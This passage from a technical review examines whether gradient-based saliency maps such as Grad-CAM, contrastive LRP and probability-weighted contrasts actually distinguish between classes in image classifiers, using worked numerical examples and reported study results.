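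Negative activations can also make Grad-CAM highlight the wrong positions. Suppose a feature has activations of 2 and −3 at two positions, and a later ReLU lets through only positive values. If the derivatives of the logit are −0.4 and 0, Grad-CAM averages them to get a weight of −0.2, then multiplies the activations by this weight to get −0.4 and 0.6. The map then highlights the second position, where the feature has no effect on the logit. Some of the difference between two classes' maps at such a layer could come from errors like this.

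The final normalisation layer contains all of the classifier's input, so using it is closer to how Grad-CAM is usually applied on ResNet-50. Grad-CAM did not pass there. The five retrained networks show that the CIFAR-100 result did not come from one lucky training run, but they don't show whether the architecture or the choice of layer caused it.

This finding is compatible with the poor pointing-game scores that Rebuffi and colleagues found for Grad-CAM at earlier layers. The overlap test measures only whether the two maps differ, and they can differ without highlighting the right object.

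### What the projection in CASE does

CASE changes the weights that Grad-CAM uses. It looks up which classes the network most often confuses with the chosen class on a validation set, three by default, and averages their gradients at the layer. If g is the chosen class's gradient and ḡ is this average, CASE replaces g with

g⊥ = g − [(g · ḡ) / ‖ḡ‖²] ḡ.

This subtracts the part of g that points along ḡ, leaving a remainder perpendicular to ḡ. CASE then uses the remainder to weight and combine the feature maps, as Grad-CAM does with the full gradient.

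In the dog-cat example with a fur weight of 4, the gradients are proportional to (2, −1, 4) and (−1, 2, 4). When each class is the other's only contrast class, the fraction in the formula is 12/21, and the remainders are about (2.57, −2.14, 1.71) and (−2.14, 2.57, 1.71). The cosine between the two heatmaps falls from 0.8 to 0.31. Fur still appears in both maps because the projection removes a direction in feature space rather than the features the classes share.

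The projection also makes the overlap test much easier to pass. When two classes are each other's only contrast class, the cosine between their remainders is the negative of the cosine between their original gradients. In the example, it goes from 0.57 to −0.57. If the original cosine were 0.95, the remainders would have a cosine of −0.95, but each remainder would keep only about 10% of its gradient's squared length. Rescaling would then make the maps of these small remainders as bright as any other map. The test compares a network's two most likely classes, which are often classes it confuses, so the low overlaps partly follow from the design of CASE.

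Averaging three contrast classes makes this effect less exact. Williamson and colleagues also tried 1, 5 and 10 contrast classes and found little systematic change in the overlap. Comparing 10% or 15% of the pixels instead of 5% had a larger effect, consistently raising the overlap.

Their other test depends less on the projection. They hid the pixels that were brightest in each map and measured how much the network's confidence in its prediction fell. CASE and Grad-CAM did not differ significantly on any of the four networks. On ConvNeXt, the average drop in probability was 0.205 for CASE, significantly larger than for AblationCAM (0.170) and LayerCAM (0.169). On VGG-19, CASE's average drop was 0.132, significantly smaller than for LayerCAM (0.154) and ScoreCAM (0.147). The paper's text also lists Grad-CAM++ as beating CASE on VGG-19, but the reported average drop for Grad-CAM++ is smaller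 than CASE's, at 0.102.

Williamson and colleagues suggest that the features that distinguish a class are not always the ones whose removal lowers confidence most. This is plausible, since hiding a dog's whole head could lower confidence more than hiding the one detail that separates its breed from a similar one. If they are right, though, the confidence test does not confirm that CASE found the distinguishing details. The overlap results show that CASE's maps differ more between classes, and the confidence results show that the regions these maps highlight are about as important to the prediction as those Grad-CAM highlights.

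### Reconciling the overlap with negative correlations

Rebuffi and colleagues found negative correlations between Grad-CAM maps on VGG-16, while Williamson and colleagues found high overlap on the closely related VGG-19. The choice of classes could explain much of this difference. Rebuffi and colleagues compared the most likely class with the least likely one, and Williamson and colleagues compared the two most likely.

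The table gives hypothetical contributions to three logits, before Grad-CAM's ReLU, for a photograph of a terrier. The dog covers the first two of four positions.

| Class | Contributions by position | Grad-CAM map |
|---|---|---|
| Correct terrier breed | (5, 3, −1, −1) | (5, 3, 0, 0) |
| Similar terrier breed | (4, 3, −1, −1) | (4, 3, 0, 0) |
| Flute | (−4, −2, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

The maps for the two terriers have a correlation of 0.99, while those for the correct terrier and the flute have a correlation of −0.94. In a network like ResNet-50, the contributions add up to the class's logit, apart from constants. The two most likely classes both have large positive totals, which usually come from the object in a photograph of one object. The least likely class has a low total, often because the object's contributions are negative, so after the ReLU its map may contain only patches of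 background.

The near-zero or negative Grad-CAM correlations that Li and colleagues found for the most and least likely classes also fit this account. None of these results shows how Grad-CAM treats two separate objects in one picture, such as the boxer and the tiger cat. In such a picture, both classes can have high logits that come from different regions.

### Evidence from other networks and images

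*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), a study of defects on semiconductor wafers, gives a reason to doubt that DenseNet's design makes its maps class-specific. For most types of defect, Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 highlighted a patch at the lower left or lower right and didn't follow the defect's shape. Grad-CAM on a second convolutional network also stayed in one part of the image. The evidence is indirect because the study compared maps for images of different defects, not maps for different classes on the same image.

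Williamson and colleagues limit their claims to convolutional networks, but the same mechanism can occur in vision transformers. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) shows that class activation mapping works unchanged on transformers that average their patch features before a linear classifier. Two classes with similar classifier weights will therefore get similar maps in these transformers.

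Many other vision transformers classify the image from one extra token. The patches in the last layer's output then have no effect on the logit, so Grad-CAM has to use an earlier layer. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), a review of such adaptations, found that papers often leave out details of how they combined the gradients. The map can depend on the layer and on whether the software averages the attention heads (parallel sets of attention weights) before or after applying the gradients. Two studies of the same transformer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about class sensitivity, as happened with the two layers of DenseNet-201.

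## Removing what the classes share by contrasting them

Subtracting one logit from the other before backpropagating can separate two classes that depend on the same features, which choosing another layer does not do. A feature with the same weight for both classes cancels out. In the four-pixel dog-cat example, the input gradients are (2, −1, 3, 0) for dog and (−1, 2, 3, 0) for cat, so the gradient of the dog logit minus the cat logit is (3, −3, 0, 0). The fur pixel, the brightest in both separate maps, now has a gradient of zero.

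A contrastive map between dog and cat needs only one backward pass, which starts with 1 at the dog output, −1 at the cat output and 0 at any others.

### What softmax leaves open

Srinivas and Fleuret give a general reason for working with differences in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Take any function g(x) of the image and add it to every logit:

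f̃_k(x) = f_k(x) + g(x).

Softmax cancels g(x), so the probabilities and the training loss stay the same, but the input gradient of every class changes by ∇g(x).

For example, adding five times the value of the fourth pixel to both logits changes the gradients to (2, −1, 3, 5) and (−1, 2, 3, 5), and raises their cosine similarity from 0.36 to 0.77. The fourth pixel is now the brightest in both maps, although it has no effect on the probabilities. The difference between the gradients is still (3, −3, 0, 0).

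Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that the gradient of a single logit may contain no information about how the network separates the classes. The gradient accurately describes the logit that the trained network computes, but the loss does not determine the component that the classes share, so the appearance of that component depends on side effects of the architecture and the training procedure.

In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give some idea of what those side effects are. They trained a generator to reconstruct photographs from the logits of ImageNet classifiers, then added the same constant to all the logits. For a ResNet-152 trained to resist adversarial perturbations, this mainly changed the reconstruction's contrast and sharpness. The effect was much weaker for a standard ResNet-152.

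The loss could not have encouraged the average logit to rise with image sharpness, because softmax cancels any constant added to all the logits. If the average logit does rise with sharpness, its gradient should be large around edges, and the map for every class would include those edges. This effect on the gradients is conjecture, because Teterwak and colleagues examined only reconstructions.

### Logits as log-densities

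If the shared component could be anything, it is puzzling that gradient maps show recognisable structure at all. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest an answer by treating the classifier as a model of the images themselves. They define the joint probability density of image x and class k as

p(x, k) = exp(f_k(x)) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the total equal 1. Bayes' rule then gives back the usual softmax for the probability of class k given the image. If all classes are equally common, f_k(x) equals log p(x | k) plus a constant, so

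∇f_k(x) = ∇ log p(x | k).

On this reading, the "tiger cat" gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical of tiger-cat pictures, not what made the network prefer "tiger cat" to "boxer". Two classes would have similar gradients wherever the same change, such as a cleaner edge, makes the image a more plausible picture of either.

They hypothesize that gradient maps look structured when this implicit density resembles the real distribution of images. To test this, they trained four 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-100. The first had ordinary training. The second also used score matching, which pulls the logit gradients towards those of the real log-density, and the third used a reversed version that pushes them away. The fourth had a penalty on large gradients.

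They then changed random inputs step by step to raise a chosen logit, and tested whether an independently trained classifier could recognise the class of the result. Its accuracy was 59% for the ordinary network, 73% with score matching, 16% with the reversed version and 80% with the gradient penalty. The gradient maps followed a similar pattern. Those from the score-matched and penalised networks looked least noisy and were best at finding pixels that could be replaced without lowering accuracy. These maps were even better at finding such pixels for the ordinary network than its own gradient maps were.

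These results support a link between density modelling and structured maps, but the cause is less certain. The gradient penalty is not designed to improve the density model, yet it gave the most recognisable samples, so smoother gradients alone might explain the improvement. The ordinary network was also a poor density model, giving noisy images a higher density than real ones. None of the experiments compared maps for two classes on one image. The paper's advice to avoid logit gradients where possible is therefore supported more by the softmax argument than by these experiments.

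### Splitting the input gradient

The softmax formula gives a way to separate the shared component from the rest. Taking its logarithm gives

log p_k = f_k − log Σ_j exp(f_j).

The gradient of the last term is an average of all the logit gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. Rearranging gives

∇f_k = Σ_j p_j ∇f_j + ∇ log p_k.

The first term on the right is the same for every class, and the second is specific to class k. Adding g to all the logits leaves the second term unchanged and adds ∇g to the first, because the probabilities sum to 1. In the density reading, the first term is the gradient of log p(x), where p(x) measures how plausible the image is regardless of its class.

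Any set of weights that sums to 1 could replace the probabilities in this split, and the remainder would still be unaffected by g. The simplest alternative is to give every class equal weight, which means subtracting the gradient of the mean logit. The table compares the two choices for the dog-cat example when the probability of "dog" is 0.9.

| Weights | Shared part | Dog-specific part | Cat-specific part |
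|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | (1.7, −0.7, 3, 0) | (0.3, −0.3, 0, 0) | (−2.7, 2.7, 0, 0) |
| Equal | (0.5, 0.5, 3, 0) | (1.5, −1.5, 0, 0) | (−1.5, 1.5, 0, 0) |

With two classes, the choice affects only the size of the class-specific parts, which are always multiples of (3, −3, 0, 0). With more classes, it can determine whether the contrast works. Suppose the network also has a "flute" class with a gradient of (−1, −1, −6, 0). The three gradients average to zero, so subtracting the mean changes nothing, and fur is still the brightest pixel for both dog and cat. Fur raises two of the logits but lowers the third, so its effect isn't common to all three classes. Weighting the mean by probability still removes fur if the flute's probability is close to zero.

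The gradient of a contrast between classes i and j is Jᵀ(w_i − w_j), which contains the Jacobian J whatever the weights are. It therefore still tends to be large at pixels the features are sensitive to. Magnitude maps for "boxer against tiger cat" and "boxer against flute" can look alike because both tend to highlight these pixels.

### Why the sign must stay

Contrastive maps fail if the software discards the sign. The class-specific parts for dog and cat always point in exactly opposite directions, as do the gradients of two probabilities that sum to 1. Taking absolute values and rescaling to between 0 and 1 turns both maps into (1, 1, 0, 0). Their cosine is then 1, compared with 0.93 for the ordinary magnitude maps, so removing the shared component makes the heatmaps more alike. A user who processed these gradients with the usual vanilla-gradient recipe could wrongly conclude that the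 network does not distinguish the classes. Much the same happens in a network with 1,000 classes when two of them have nearly all the probability.

One signed map with a neutral colour for zero avoids this problem and contains the same information as the two maps. Alternatively, the user can show only the positive part of each contrast, which gives (3, 0, 0, 0) for dog over cat and (0, 3, 0, 0) for cat over dog.

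The subtraction also has to come before taking absolute values. If the cat's weight on fur were −1, its gradient would be (−1, 2, −3, 0), and the signed difference would be (3, −3, 6, 0), so fur would be the pixel that best separates the classes. Subtracting the magnitude maps instead would give (1, −1, 0, 0), with a value of zero for fur.

For SmoothGrad, the simplest approach is to backpropagate the logit difference for each noisy copy of the input and average the signed gradients. Both classes then get the same noise, so the shared component cancels in every copy.

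A contrastive map does not show which class a pixel affects. The first pixel has a value of 3 because it raises the dog logit by 2 and lowers the cat logit by 1, but a pixel that raised the dog logit by 5 and the cat logit by 2 would also have a value of 3. Separate signed maps for the two classes can distinguish these cases.

### Contrastive relevance propagation

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, added a contrast between classes to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Their LRP rule passes back only positive contributions in most layers of AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. Before the contrast, the maps for a network's three most likely classes were almost identical, and a map for ten randomly chosen classes looked almost the same as those three.

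They attribute this to the ReLU gates and pooling positions, which are the same for every class, and extend the explanation to vanilla gradients. The explanation is weaker for vanilla gradients because they can still differ between classes in sign and size, as the results of Nie and colleagues suggest.

Contrastive LRP makes a second map for an opposing concept, such as "not zebra", subtracts it from the zebra map and keeps only the positive part. There are two versions of the opposing concept. One spreads the zebra's score evenly over all the other classes, and the other reverses the sign of the zebra's final-layer weights. On photographs containing both zebras and elephants, ordinary LRP highlighted both animals whichever class it was explaining, while both contrastive versions highlighted only the animal that matched the class.

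The two versions give different results in the dog-cat example. Suppose all three features have an activation of 1, so the dog logit is 2−1+1 = 2. The positive-only rule divides this score among the features with positive weights, giving (4/3, 0, 2/3) for dog, cat and fur. If "cat" is the opposing concept, its map is (0, 4/3, 2/3), and the positive part of the difference is (4/3, 0, 0), so fur disappears. Reversing the dog weights instead gives an opposing map of (0, 2, 0). The positive part of the difference is then (4/3, 0, 2/3), which still includes fur.

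Reversing the weights removes evidence against the dog but doesn't compare it with another class. It also wouldn't help with vanilla gradients, because subtracting the negative of a gradient only doubles it. Gu and colleagues treat the two versions as equivalent because both located objects about equally well on VGG-16, but that result may not hold for two classes that share features.

They also replaced a 9 by 9 pixel patch at each map's brightest point with average pixel values and measured how far the score for the correct class fell. The table gives the average drop over the ImageNet validation images.

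| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Vanilla gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |

Contrastive LRP beat ordinary LRP on both networks, though only slightly on VGG-16. A high score doesn't show that a method's maps are class-specific, although Gu and colleagues present the test as a measure of this. Guided backpropagation scored highest on VGG-16 even though its maps hardly depend on the class. Covering an important part of the only object in a photograph can lower many logits at once. The photographs of zebras and elephants are better evidence that the contrast separates classes, but they are only illustrations. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their maps for similar classes remain similar.

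### Weighting the other classes by probability

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, compare three ways of choosing what to subtract from the map of a target class t. Mean contrast subtracts the average map of all the other classes, and max contrast subtracts only the map of the most likely other class. Their own method, weighted contrast, uses

φ_t − Σ_{s≠t} α_s φ_s, with α_s = exp(f_s) / Σ_{k≠t} exp(f_k),

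where φ_s is the map for class s. The weight α_s is the probability that softmax would give class s if the target class did not exist.

For input gradients, this is the same as the class-specific part of the earlier split, apart from its scale:

∇ log p_t = (1 − p_t) (∇f_t − Σ_{s≠t} α_s ∇f_s).

A user can therefore get a weighted contrast from a single backward pass that starts at the softmax probability. Wang and Wang show that this also works for linear approximation and for Grad-CAM without its final ReLU.

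The factor 1 − p_t makes the gradient very small when the network is very confident. In the dog-cat example, ∇ log p_dog is (0.3, −0.3, 0, 0) when the probability of "dog" is 0.9, but only (0.003, −0.003, 0, 0) when it is 0.999. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise, for instance from randomness in training, can easily dominate gradients this small. Rescaling would then display the noise at full brightness. The logit difference and the weighted contrast avoid this problem because both stay at (3, −3, 0, 0) for any probability.

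On photographs of birds from 200 species, mean contrast produced almost the same Grad-CAM maps as no contrast. At the same positions, some of the other 199 species had positive values and others had negative values, so they largely cancelled in the average. Max contrast produced exactly opposite maps for the two most likely species because each is the other's strongest rival, the problem described above. Weighted contrast also took account of the third most likely species.

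To test the maps, Wang and Wang blurred each image except where the map was positive and measured how the network divided its probability between its top two classes. They used only images whose second class had a probability above 0.1. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge repeated the experiment with their own code in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025). The table shows the target class's average share of the probability for Grad-CAM on the bird photographs.

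| Study and target class | Before blurring | Ordinary Grad-CAM | Weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, most likely | 0.710 | 0.752 | 0.845 |
| Original, second most likely | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 |
| Reproduction, most likely | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Reproduction, second most likely | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |

Keeping only the regions that a contrastive map marked as favouring the second class usually made that class the network's top prediction, but doing the same with an ordinary Grad-CAM map did not. This is good evidence that the contrast finds regions that matter for telling two similar birds apart. The reproduction confirms the numbers, although its heatmaps had much larger negative areas than the originals, probably because the two studies displayed them differently.

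A second experiment tested input gradients on nine ImageNet networks. It changed every pixel value very slightly in the direction of the map's sign. Weighted contrast raised the target's probability and the network's accuracy the most. A higher logit did not reliably come with higher accuracy. Eriksson and colleagues found errors in the published equations and step size but got similar results after correcting them. They find this unsurprising because the gradient of a probability should change that probability more effectively than the gradient of a logit.

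They also tested Grad-CAM on images for which the second class had a probability below 0.1. With only the positive regions left unblurred, the top class averaged 0.981 with ordinary maps and 0.979 with contrastive ones, so the contrast barely changed those regions. They suggest that the maps of many unlikely classes cancel each other in the weighted sum. A contrast may still be useful here if the network is confidently wrong. Subtracting the correct class's logit directly would then be better, because probability weights could give that class almost no influence.

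### How the final layer was trained

The choice of loss can change a map even if the rest of the network stays the same. *How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that adding the same vector to every class's final-layer weights adds the same amount to every logit. This doesn't change the cross-entropy loss, because the loss applies softmax to the logits.

In the dog-cat example, subtracting 1 from both fur weights leaves all the probabilities unchanged but changes the input gradients to (2, −1, 0, 0) and (−1, 2, 0, 0), lowering their cosine from 0.36 to −0.8. Gairola and colleagues built two equivalent final layers in this way for a real network and made LRP maps on grids of four photographs. With one layer, 65.7% of the map's positive values fell in the correct quarter, compared with only 11.9% with the other.

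Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and passes each logit through its own sigmoid function, so adding a constant to all the logits changes the loss. Raising the logits of classes that are absent from the image increases this loss, which should push the final layer towards features specific to each class.

To test this, Gairola and colleagues froze several pretrained ResNet-50 networks and trained only a new linear layer on top, once with each loss. Binary cross-entropy raised the average grid score of LRP from 52% to 92% for features from DINO, a method of training without labels, and from 19% to 51% for CLIP. The two classifiers trained on each network had the same Jacobian up to the final layer, so the gains came entirely from the class weights.

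These results don't carry over directly to vanilla gradients or SmoothGrad, which the study did not test. For ordinary networks, neither gradient times input nor Grad-CAM improved consistently. For gradient times input, Gairola and colleagues attribute this to shattered gradients. Better class weights may not help much if the Jacobian makes the pixel-level map too noisy.

### When to use a plain logit map

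*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes the question "Why P?" from "Why P, rather than Q?". A contrastive map suits the second question. A plain logit map is better for the first, because evidence for a class still counts if it also supports another class.

Suppose a network recognises both boxers and bulldogs by a broad muzzle. Contrasting the two classes would remove the muzzle from the heatmap if both logits respond to it equally. Removing it is correct for explaining why the network chose one breed over the other, but misleading for explaining what the "boxer" score depends on. Wang and Wang likewise found that maps based on logits were better at locating objects, while maps based on probabilities were better at showing what separates the classes.

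Contrasting two classes can also hide a fault in the network. If a watermark raises the "boxer" and "tiger cat" logits equally, it cancels out of the difference between them, even though it may be why both classes scored higher than all the others. The plain signed map for each class would show the watermark.

In a softmax network, a plain logit map includes the shared component, which the loss doesn't determine. This problem doesn't arise when each class has its own sigmoid output, as in networks that can assign several labels to one image. The gradient of a class's probability is then p_k(1 − p_k)∇f_k, so the logit and the probability give the same map up to scale.
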